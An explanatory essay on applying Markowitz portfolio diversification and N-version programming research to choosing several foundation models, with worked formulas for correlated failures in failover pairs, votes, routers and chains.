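# Can Markowitz diversification guide the choice of foundation models so that deployed AI systems fail together less often?

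## Background: portfolio choice, foundation models and failures that coincide

A hospital or bank that rents two or three AI models for critical work needs to know whether they will fail together. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail on about 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both fail on one in 20, and the second model adds no protection. Each model's failure rate is 5% in both situations, so the buyer can't tell from those rates alone how often the models will fail together.

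Investors have a similar problem with shares that lose value together. Since Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the standard method has been to combine assets whose returns are weakly correlated. Investors usually estimate these correlations from past returns. People who deploy AI systems could try the same method by recording where each model failed, computing the correlations between the models' failures, and renting a set of models for which they are low. Whether this works depends on how closely a model's failures resemble an asset's returns, and on how well past failures predict future ones.

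*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term foundation model for a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others use for many different tasks. Few organisations train their own. Most rent one from a vendor, a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI that runs the model and charges for its use. A deployment is a model at work in a particular place, such as a hospital's triage assistant, together with the instructions, software and data the hospital put around it.

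*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that training a foundation model costs so much that the developer has to spread the expense over a great deal of use. As a result, a few models underlie very many deployments. This creates a risk of what engineers call common-mode failure, in which several components fail together because of a shared cause or weakness. Bommasani and colleagues compare a flaw in a foundation model to a manufacturing fault in a part that goes into many cars or airplanes. Two hospitals that use the same model share all of its flaws, so a hospital might use two different models in the hope that their flaws differ.

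### How many organisations rent several models

Large companies now commonly buy from more than one vendor. In January, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), published by the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, reported that the share of enterprises running three or more model families had risen from 68% to 81%. The figures come from a survey of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Messer (2026) included them in a chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, an opinion piece for Fortune in October.

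The 81% covers model families "in testing or production", so it includes trials that never reached a customer. Of the surveyed companies, 44% had Anthropic's models in production, and over 63% had them in production or testing. The executives were not a random sample, and Wang and colleagues say that companies ahead in AI may be over-represented. The figure is decent evidence that big firms try several vendors, but weaker evidence that they depend on several.

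Records of actual use show the same pattern. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models, based on 2026 data from over a thousand customers of the monitoring company. Those models can all come from one vendor, though, so payment data are a better guide to how many businesses use more than one vendor. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reported that 16% of the businesses using Ramp's spending software paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52% of the customers of either vendor used both. Given the adoption rates in the same article, that works out at roughly 23% of all businesses on Ramp.

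In October, the latest month with figures, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The first two shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses paid both. Okta, whose software manages employees' logins, found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform at once in June 2026. Its count leaves out companies that reach models through a cloud provider or a central gateway.

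But a company with three vendors may have no backup for any task, because companies mostly match models to tasks. Ramp describes firms that pay two vendors because their engineers and sales staff like different models. Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead in customer support and general chatbots, and Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis. If a firm writes its code with one vendor's model and answers its customers with another's, each service stops when its own model stops.

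Moving a service from one model to another also takes work. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year but kept the application around it. Within that group, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found the swap close to a change of settings. In the same group, 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the old model. Engineers write prompts, tools and tests around one model, and "a new model just maybe acts differently", as Ben Kus of the software company Box told Marshall. A second model is therefore a backup only if engineers have already built and tested the application for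 it. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the 81% have done that.

### No answer, a wrong answer, a harmful action

"Failure" covers events that need quite different protection. In the simplest case, the model returns no answer, either because the vendor's service is down, as in the outages of 3 September 2026, or because the customer has exceeded its quota (the "rate limit") and the vendor refuses the request. Datadog found that 5% of its customers' model calls returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March. Exceeded rate limits caused 60% of the February errors and almost a third of those in March. Software detects this kind of failure at once and can send the request to another model.

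A model can reply on time but give a wrong answer, for example by missing a dangerous drug interaction or misreading an income on a loan application. Wrong answers come with no error code, so error counts like Datadog's leave most of them out. A second model can help catch them if its answer differs from the first, because the disagreement is a reason to ask a person to check. If both models give the same wrong answer, the comparison raises no alarm, and the agreement may even make staff more confident in it.

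A model working as an agent operates other software and takes steps itself, so it can do harmful things such as paying a fraudulent invoice or deleting patient records. A second model helps here only if it checks a step before the first model carries it out, because a good answer afterwards does not undo the harm.

How well two models complement each other can depend on which of these failures the buyer is trying to avoid. Vendors with separate data centres might almost never have outages at the same time, yet still sell models that misread the same scans. Before using correlations, a buyer therefore has to specify which kind of failure they describe.

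### Markowitz's method

Markowitz proposed choosing a portfolio by weighing its expected return against its variance. He rejected maximising expected return alone because that rule would put all the money in the single asset with the highest expected return (ties aside), whereas investors sensibly diversify. He also rejected the idea that holding enough assets eliminates risk, because returns are "too intercorrelated" for the good and bad surprises to cancel out.

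The expected return of an asset is the average of its possible returns, each weighted by its probability. An asset that gains 30% or loses 10% with equal chance has an expected return of 10%. Variance measures how far the returns spread around the expected return, and is the probability-weighted average of the squared deviations from it. In this example, both outcomes deviate by 20 percentage points, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is in the same units as the return and here equals 20%.

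Covariance measures whether the first asset and a second of the same kind move together. It is the average, over all possible outcomes, of the first asset's deviation multiplied by the second's. This product is positive when both assets do well or both do badly, and negative when one does well and the other does badly. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If the two assets move in the same direction half the time, r is 0. If they do so three quarters of the time, the covariance is 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02, and r is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5.

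The expected return of a portfolio is just the weighted average of the expected returns in it. Its variance is less simple. With shares w₁ and w₂ of the money in two assets whose standard deviations are s₁ and s₂,

portfolio variance = w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + 2w₁w₂ r s₁s₂

Only the third term depends on how the assets move together. With half the money in each of the two assets above, the formula reduces to 0.02 + 0.02r. For r = 0 the variance is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 14.14%. Kritzman (2003) works through the same figures in the textbook chapter *The Nobel Prize* and points out that risk falls by nearly 30% with no loss of expected return. For r = 0.5 the standard deviation is 17.3%, and for r = 1 it is back at 20%. The chance that both assets lose money in the same period also rises with r, from 25% to 37.5% and then 50%, although neither asset becomes riskier on its own.

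What happens with more than two? Take n assets with the same variance, put 1/n of the money in each, and let every pair have the same correlation r. The portfolio variance is the sum of n terms for the single assets, each equal to variance/n², and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to r × variance/n². Adding them up gives

portfolio variance = variance × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

As n grows, 1/n approaches zero and the bracket approaches r, so the portfolio variance never falls below r × variance, however many assets the investor adds. The table gives the bracket, which is the portfolio's variance as a share of one asset's variance, for a few values.

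| Correlation r | 1 asset | 2 assets | 3 assets | 5 assets | 10 assets | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second asset removes a tenth of the variance, and the next eight together remove less than that. The shared risk, r × variance, remains however many assets are added. The rest, (1 − r) × variance/n, is diversifiable risk, which shrinks with each added asset. Finance textbooks usually call these systematic and unsystematic risk, after the work of William Sharpe. Real assets do not all have the same correlation, but the result hardly changes. With equal weights, the variance tends towards the average covariance between pairs. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*,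 called this the "law of the average covariance".

So the choice of assets can matter more than their number. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. With invented but plausible correlations of 0.5 between railways and 0.2 between firms from different industries, a portfolio of sixty railways has 51% of the variance of a single share, while a portfolio of five firms from different industries has 36%.

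For each level of variance, some combination of assets gives the highest expected return, and these combinations form the efficient frontier. An investor should hold one of them, and which one depends on how much variance they will accept for more return.

The investor can also hold cash, which adds almost nothing to the variance because its return hardly varies. James Tobin showed, as Kritzman recounts, that the investor can first build an efficient portfolio of risky assets and then decide separately how much of the total to hold in a riskless one.

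The method requires an expected return and a variance for every asset, and a covariance for every pair. The number of covariances grows from three for three securities to 4,950 for 100. In his paper, Markowitz takes the investor's beliefs about returns as given and assumes for simplicity that they do not change over time. Near the end, he suggests using figures from some past period as a tentative set for people with practical judgment to correct. He thought better methods must exist, but wrote that he had read "only the first page of the first chapter" of that story.

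### Candidate counterparts in the choice of models

Applying the method to AI requires a counterpart for each ingredient. One counterpart is the workload, the mix of inputs that a deployment receives, including their subject and the form of answer required. Another is pairwise error correlation, a number up to 1 that measures how far two models fail on the same inputs, beyond what their separate failure rates imply.

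| Portfolio ingredient | Meaning in finance | Candidate counterpart in model choice |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | A share, bond or other holding | A foundation model from a particular vendor |
| Return | Gain or loss over a period | Success or failure on one input; the average over the workload is the success rate |
| Variance | Spread of returns around their average | Spread of a model's results around its success rate |
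| Correlation | Tendency of two returns to move together | Pairwise error correlation |
| Weight | Share of the money in one asset | Share of requests that go to one model, or the weight of its vote in a joint answer |
| Cash | A holding with almost no variance | A fallback that uses no foundation model, such as a clinician, a loan officer or a fixed rule |

Under this plan, a hospital would run every candidate model on a sample of its own workload and log each kind of failure separately. It would compute each model's failure rate and the correlation between each pair of models' errors. It would then use the formula to find the set of models, and the share of requests for each, with the lowest variance at an acceptable success rate.

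## When the portfolio formula applies to a set of models, and when it does not

Markowitz's variance formula relies on the fact that a portfolio's return is the weighted sum of its assets' returns. If half the money is in a share that gains 30% and half is in one that loses 10%, the portfolio gains 10%. But with a set of AI models, engineers decide how to combine the outputs into one result. They might average the outputs, or call the second model only when the first breaks down. The formula applies if the system's failure is a weighted sum of the models' failures, which is not true of most arrangements in use.

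### Averaged numerical forecasts

Suppose a hospital asks two models to forecast how many patients will arrive tomorrow and staffs its wards for the average of the two forecasts. If one forecast is 20 too high and the other 10 too low, the average is 5 too high. Averaging the forecasts also averages their errors, so the portfolio formula holds exactly, with errors in place of returns.

Bates and Granger applied this to forecasts in 1969, in *The Combination of Forecasts* (reprinted 2001). They thought it unwise to keep only the forecast that seemed better, as most statisticians and businessmen did, because the other nearly always contains some useful independent information. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reproduce their example of forecasting the passenger miles that airlines flew in 1953. One method had a mean squared error of 196 and the other 188, but the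 plain average of the two forecasts had an error of 150, a fifth lower than the better method's. In July the errors were −24 and 10, which average to −7. In March they were 18 and 24, so the average was worse than the better forecast. Averaging helped over the year even though the errors had opposite signs in only five of the twelve months and their correlation was about 0.56, if both methods were right on average.

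Equal shares are not always best. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the two errors, r their correlation, and w the weight of the first forecast. Setting the derivative of the portfolio variance to zero gives the minimum-variance weight of Bates and Granger:

w = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

For two equally accurate forecasts, w is ½ at any correlation below 1. For the airline forecasts it is 0.47, and using it would have lowered the mean squared error from 149.98 to 149.87, a negligible improvement. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that the less accurate forecast gets a negative weight once r exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.6, the best weights are 1.08 and −0.08, so the forecaster subtracts a little of the worse forecast to cancel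 part of the error that both share. These weights assume known variances and correlations. Forecasters have to estimate them, and the plain average then often does better.

Bates and Granger's weights also require forecasts with no bias, meaning that each is right on average. Language models may well break this condition. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace the general result to Ueda and Nakano (1996), who split the expected squared error of an average into three parts. For n models with equal weights, and leaving aside noise that no model could predict,

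expected squared error = (average bias)² + average variance/n + (1 − 1/n) × average covariance

The last two terms are Markowitz's formula for an equally weighted portfolio. The first is new, and adding models shrinks it only if their biases point in different directions. If three models each underestimate a patient's risk by ten points on average, their average does too, however weakly their other errors correlate. Similarly, the combined airline forecast was too high in every month from May to December. When Liu and Vasnev added half of each month's error to the next month's forecast, the mean squared error fell from 150 to 103, a larger reduction than averaging had produced.

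Forecasters still use Markowitz's method this way. In *Estimating Ensemble weights for Bagging Regressors based on the Mean-Variance portfolio framework*, Pérez-Rodríguez, Fernández-Navarro and Ashley (2025) used it to weight numerical prediction models on 75 datasets and reported better overall results than with other weighting methods. *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework* (2025) applies minimum-variance weights to forecasts of Nordic electricity prices.

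### Portfolio theory inside a single language model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers before it produces words, and these lists can be averaged even though words can't. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, ran each input through several slightly different versions of one small model, which they call streams, and took a weighted average of the resulting lists. They treat each stream's list as the right list plus noise, so with equal weights, the variance of the averaged noise follows the portfolio formula, with streams in place of assets.

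To relate variance to hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements), they count an output as a hallucination when its error reaches some tolerance δ. If v is the variance of the averaged noise, the chance of a hallucination is at most v/(v + δ²). If each stream's noise has variance δ², this upper limit is 50% for one stream, 20% for four uncorrelated streams, and 38% for four streams with a correlation of 0.5. The true chance could be far lower.

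In one paper, researchers trained the streams of a half-billion-parameter model to differ from one another. With four streams, the model's score on a test of spotting hallucinated summaries rose from 0.400 to 0.502. The paper calls this a 25.6% reduction in hallucinations, but that figure is the relative rise in the score. If the score is the share of right answers, wrong answers fell by about 17%. More streams did not always help, because the correlation between them can grow with their number.

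On three of the four tests of factual knowledge, a single stream did best, and on the fourth the gain from averaging was 0.8%. This fits the error decomposition. The streams are variants of one model, so a fact the model never learned is missing from all of them, and averaging can't supply it. The experiment supports using the formula inside one small model. It doesn't give a buyer a way to combine Claude with GPT, because vendors don't publish these internal numbers and each model encodes text differently.

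### Traffic split between vendors

A hospital could instead send half of its requests to one vendor and half to another, at random. If the models fail on 4% and 6% of the workload, the hospital should expect failures on 5% of its requests. Because only one model answers each request, the correlation between the models' errors does not affect this figure. Sending every request to the better model would lower the expected failure rate to 4%. Markowitz rejected the rule that investors should put everything into the asset with the highest expected return, but the equivalent rule is right for a buyer who only wants as few failures as possible.

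Splitting requests between two vendors does reduce how much the failure rate varies from day to day. Suppose each vendor is down on 1% of days, independently of the other. A hospital with one vendor loses all its requests on 1% of days, while a hospital that splits them equally loses all of them on 0.01% of days and half of them on 1.98% of days. Both lose 1% of their requests in the long run, but the split halves the variance of the daily loss. The portfolio formula applies here because each day's failure rate is a weighted sum of the vendors' failure rates.

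Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how harm grows with the number of failures in a day. If the staff can handle half of the triage by hand but not all of it, the split prevents the worst days. It has no benefit if each missed warning harms one patient regardless of how many others are missed that day.

Variance is a poor target for single answers. If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, a model with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the failure rate determines the variance. A model that fails on every input has zero variance and would therefore be rated risk-free. Below a failure rate of 50%, fewer failures always mean less variance, so the buyer has no trade-off between the two and no efficient frontier to choose from.

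### Failover pairs

In a failover pair, the second model takes over when the first fails, so the system fails only if both do. That makes the system's failure a product of the two models' failures and not a sum. Keep the scores of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models fail, so its average is the joint failure rate of the pair. The covariance is the average of (score₁ − p₁)(score₂ − p₂), which multiplies out to P(both fail) − p₁p₂. It also equals r times the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Therefore

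P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where r is the pairwise error correlation. The first term is the joint failure rate under independence, and the second is what the correlation adds. For two models that each fail on 5% of inputs, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation r | Both models fail | One model's failure rate divided by the pair's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 6.9 |
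| 0.2 | 1.20% | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 3.10% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5.00% | 1 |

A correlation of 0.4 reduces the gain from failover from twentyfold to 2.3-fold, because it makes joint failure 8.6 times as frequent as it would be under independence. The same correlation matters much less to an investor, since it raises the variance of an equally weighted pair of assets by only 40%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) derives the covariance term for pairs of AI agents and warns that engineers who assume independence overestimate the reliability of redundant designs.

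Using more reliable models doesn't remove the limit that correlated failures place on the benefit of adding a second model, if the correlation r stays the same. When both models fail at rate p, the chance that the second fails when the first has failed is p + r(1 − p). This is close to r when failures are rare and never below it, so adding the second model can reduce the failure rate by a factor of at most 1/r. For two models that each fail on 1% of inputs, the reduction would be a factor of 100 if their failures were independent, but it is only about 2.5 at a correlation of 0.4.

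A buyer also can't find the equivalent of a hedge, an asset that rises when another falls. If two models each fail 5% of the time, the correlation between their failures can't go below about −0.05, because at that point they never fail together, whereas two assets can have a correlation of −1.

The correlation is also misleading when the failure rates differ. Suppose one model fails on 1% of inputs and the other on 10%. Their correlation can be at most about 0.3, and at that value the weaker model fails on every input where the better one fails, so it is useless as a backup. The models in the table did better as backups, even with a correlation of 0.4. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the correlation and similar measures ranked their experimental conditions in the wrong order because the agents failed at different rates. Buyers should therefore compare pairs by P(both fail), which they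 can measure directly by running both models on the same inputs.

All these figures assume that the system notices when the first model has failed. Let d be the share of the first model's failures that the software detects. If detection doesn't depend on whether the second model would also fail, and there are no false alarms, then

system failure rate = (1 − d)p₁ + d × P(both fail)

For an outage, d is close to 1 and the pair gets the full benefit. For a confident wrong answer, d is close to 0 without some further check, so the system fails on 5% of inputs however good the second model is. If the software detects half of the failures, the system fails on 3.6% of inputs at a correlation of 0.4. Removing the correlation would lower this to 2.6%, while detecting every failure at the same correlation of 0.4 would lower it to 2.15%. A buyer in this position gains more from better detection than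 from a less correlated backup.

### Majority votes

When three models vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong if at least two of them are wrong. If each model fails on 5% of inputs and the failures are independent, the vote is wrong on 0.73% of inputs. If each pair's failures have a correlation of 0.4, the vote could be wrong on anywhere from 2.15% to 6.45% of inputs, so it could fail more often than a single model. The exact rate depends on how often all three fail together, which the pairwise correlations don't determine.

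Disagreement among models helps a buyer judge an average of their forecasts, though it may not help with a vote. Wood and colleagues recount a result of Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), that the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the forecasts minus their spread around the average. For the airline forecasts, this gives 192 − 42 = 150. A forecaster can calculate the spread, 42, before anyone knows how many miles the airlines flew.

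For answers that are simply right or wrong, Wood and colleagues prove that the benefit of combining models can't be calculated from their disagreement alone, whatever rule combines the answers. Suppose two models recommend approving a loan and one recommends refusing it. A majority vote corrects one model's mistake if approval is right, but overrules the only correct model if refusal is right. The disagreement is identical in both cases, so the buyer needs a sample of inputs with known correct answers to estimate the benefit of a vote.

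### Routers and cascades

A router is software that reads each request and chooses a model to answer it. Suppose half of a hospital's questions concern hearts and half concern skin. Model A fails on 2% of the heart questions and 8% of the skin questions, and model B does the reverse. Each model fails on 5% overall, and splitting the questions randomly between them would give the same rate. A router that sends each question to the better model for its subject fails on only 2%. The system's failure rate is still an average of the models' failure rates, but the weights now depend on the input. The router helps by lowering the average failure rate, which the variance formula doesn't describe.

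Even a perfect router can't help when every model would be wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that any router, vote or cascade that returns one of the models' own answers must therefore have a failure rate at least as high as the models' joint failure rate. For two models that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4 between their failures, that minimum is 2.15%. A real router has to choose based on the request alone, without knowing which model will get it right, so its failure rate may be well above the minimum.

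A cascade sends each request to a cheap model first and passes it on to a stronger model if a checker flags the first answer as doubtful. The detection formula for failover pairs applies here too, except that the checker will also flag some right answers, and the stronger model may then get those requests wrong. Chen tested a cascade from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.8, using agreement among GPT-5-nano's repeated answers as the checker. The cascade was 12 percentage points more accurate than one that passed on requests at random for the same cost. Chen then added noise until the checker was hardly better than chance, and the advantage shrank to about 1 point.

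### One model reviewing another

If a person reviews every input on which two models disagree, an error gets through only when both models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often two wrong answers match. For the 5% pair with a correlation of 0.4, at least one model is wrong on 7.85% of inputs, and both are wrong in 27% of those cases. If half of the double errors match, 1.1% of all inputs produce an unnoticed error, and a person has to review about 6.8%. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so all the double errors get through, which is 2.15% of inputs.

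A second model can also review the first model's answer and approve or reject it. The system's failure rate is then p₁ multiplied by the share of the first model's errors that the reviewer approves. The reviewer's own error rate on the original task is a poor predictor of that share, because the share depends only on how the reviewer handles the first model's errors. A reviewer that is right on 95% of all inputs might still approve most of those errors.

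Many developers use one model for both jobs and change only the instructions. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and varied whether the two agents used the same model. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. If the copies failed equally often, the second failed on about 95% of the tasks where the first had failed. Some of this overlap could come from the handoff, since a bad first step may spoil the second. But the overlap fell when a different model replaced the second copy, so sharing a model explains at least part of it. The second copy was not reviewing the first copy's work, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a model will catch its own mistakes.

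### Chains in which every step must succeed

For some systems, correlated failures are an advantage. Suppose an agent uses one model to read the figures on an invoice and another to enter them in the accounts. The result is wrong if either model fails, which happens with probability p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail). If each model fails on 5% of invoices, the agent fails on 9.75% if the failures are independent, 7.85% if their correlation is 0.4, and 5% if the models always fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for two steps, and *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) extends it to any number of steps whose failures have a strong form of positive dependence. A buyer who picked the two least correlated models for this agent, as they would for a failover pair, would make it fail more often.

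## Why independently built systems fail on the same inputs

Models built by different teams can still fail on the same inputs, so buying from two vendors does not guarantee independent failures. Software engineers in the 1970s hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, and the theory and experiments that followed explain why separate teams are not enough.

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All N versions run on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978. They borrowed the idea from hardware, where engineers install three identical parts so that two can outvote a broken one. Copies of a program would all contain the same mistakes, so the versions have to be different programs.

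Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe early uses of multi-version programming. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. The approach was attractive because, if failures were independent, three versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would produce a wrong majority on only about three in a million.

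### Separate teams, same hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separate development does not make failures independent, even if the teams do not influence each other. Programmers might write many different programs for the same specification. The difficulty d(x) of an input x is the share of all these possible programs that fail on x.

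Two teams working separately are like two random draws from this population. On a given input, each team's program fails with probability d(x), and neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability d(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of d(x)² over the workload. For any quantity, the average of the square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = (mean of d)² + variance of d

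The mean of d is the failure rate p of a typical version, so the first term is the rate at which both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one version's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Comparing this formula with the one for failover pairs gives the pairwise error correlation, r = variance of d / (p(1 − p)).

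Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 41%. A typical version fails on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5% of inputs. Two versions both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69% of inputs, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. The variance of difficulty is 0.0169 − 0.0025 = 0.0144, so the correlation r between their failures is 0.0144/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.30.

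No team in this example copied another. A positive correlation between two AI models' errors therefore does not prove that they share training data, because some questions may be hard for any model.

Majority votes are also less reliable than they would be if versions failed independently. In the example, a vote of three versions is wrong on 3.7% of inputs, compared with 0.73% under independence. Eckhardt and Lee assumed one distribution of difficulty, with an average failure rate of one in 5,000, and calculated that a vote would need seventeen versions to be wrong less than once in a billion inputs, compared with five under independence.

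Adding versions can do harm. On an input that 60% of the possible programs get wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and larger votes are wrong more often. As the number of versions grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of inputs that more than half of the possible programs get wrong (leaving aside inputs with a difficulty of exactly one half). More versions can't remove these failures, just as more assets can't remove the shared risk of a portfolio.

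### Two ways of building a system

Engineers can also make the teams work differently, for example by assigning them different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the proof to this case. An input now has a difficulty dA(x) for programs built by process A and a difficulty dB(x) for programs built by process B. On a given input, a version from each process fails with probability dA(x)dB(x). Averaging over the workload gives

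P(both fail) = (mean of dA)(mean of dB) + covariance of dA and dB

If the two processes find the same inputs equally hard, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. If inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

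If the difficulties remain 1% and 41%, and 10% of inputs are hard for each process, each version still fails on 5% of inputs. The joint failure rate depends on how many hard inputs the two processes share.

| Share of each process's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Both fail | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69% | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.89% | 0.13 |
| A tenth | 0.25% | 0 |
| None | 0.09% | −0.03 |

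The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is at most the average of the rates for two A versions and for two B versions, because ab is at most (a² + b²)/2 for any two numbers a and b. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* accordingly describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case. But two A versions are a better choice than a mixed pair if B's programs fail more often than A's on every input.

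The covariance of dA and dB is the nearest counterpart of Markowitz's covariance between two returns. It measures whether the two processes tend to go wrong on the same inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs in the workload, much as Markowitz's covariance measures whether two investments tend to do badly in the same periods. Testers can gather data faster than investors, because they can run two models on thousands of inputs in an afternoon instead of waiting for another year of returns.

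The covariance also changes with the workload, even if the systems stay the same. If the share of hard inputs in the first example doubles to 20%, the joint failure rate of two versions rises from 1.69% to 3.37%.

dA(x) describes all the systems that process A might have produced, but a buyer rents only one of them. Two particular systems can share many more or many fewer failures than the average pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) therefore conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers have to measure a pair's reliability directly, because they can't deduce it from the fact that separate teams built the two systems.

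For foundation models, the process is how a vendor trains its models. Vendors use overlapping text and similar methods, so two vendors' processes may be only partly different. One way to check is to compare their models' errors on question-answering benchmarks.

### Twenty-seven students and one million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of independence. They gave the same specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult reference books but not discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

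Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs and checked the results against those of a reference program. A run counted as a failure if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

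About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and those that Knight and Leveson analysed first all involved programs from both universities. Some students tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds.

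The cosine fault also shows that programs with the same mistake need not fail together. It caused 71 to 206 failures in each of the four programs, but made more than one fail on the same input only eight times. Its effects depended on the rest of each program.

Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment and did not think it caused the shared failures. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which is what Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson did acknowledge that the experiment was limited, since it covered one small problem and most of the programmers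 had little work experience.

### The same experiment with coding agents

A language model can now write another version in minutes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped with software for writing, running and correcting code. The study used the 1986 specification and combined 23 models with three programming languages, Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the resulting 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the one million inputs.

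| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Observed number divided by that under independence | 9.9 | 3.7 |

One of the agents' programs failed 10,469 times, more than all the others together, and a program that bad shares many failures with the others by chance. The lower ratio therefore does not mean that the agents failed more independently than the students. Without that program, only about 30 shared failures would be expected if the rest failed independently, but at least 419 would remain, about fourteen times as many. Among the Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues counted 419 shared failures, when 2.7 would be expected under independence.

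Using different programming languages did little to separate the failures. Of the 761 pairs of programs in different languages, 615 included a program that never failed, so there was no correlation between failures to measure. In 81 of the other 146 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agent systems helped only slightly. Programs from different systems failed identically in 55% of the measurable pairs, compared with 65% for programs from the same system.

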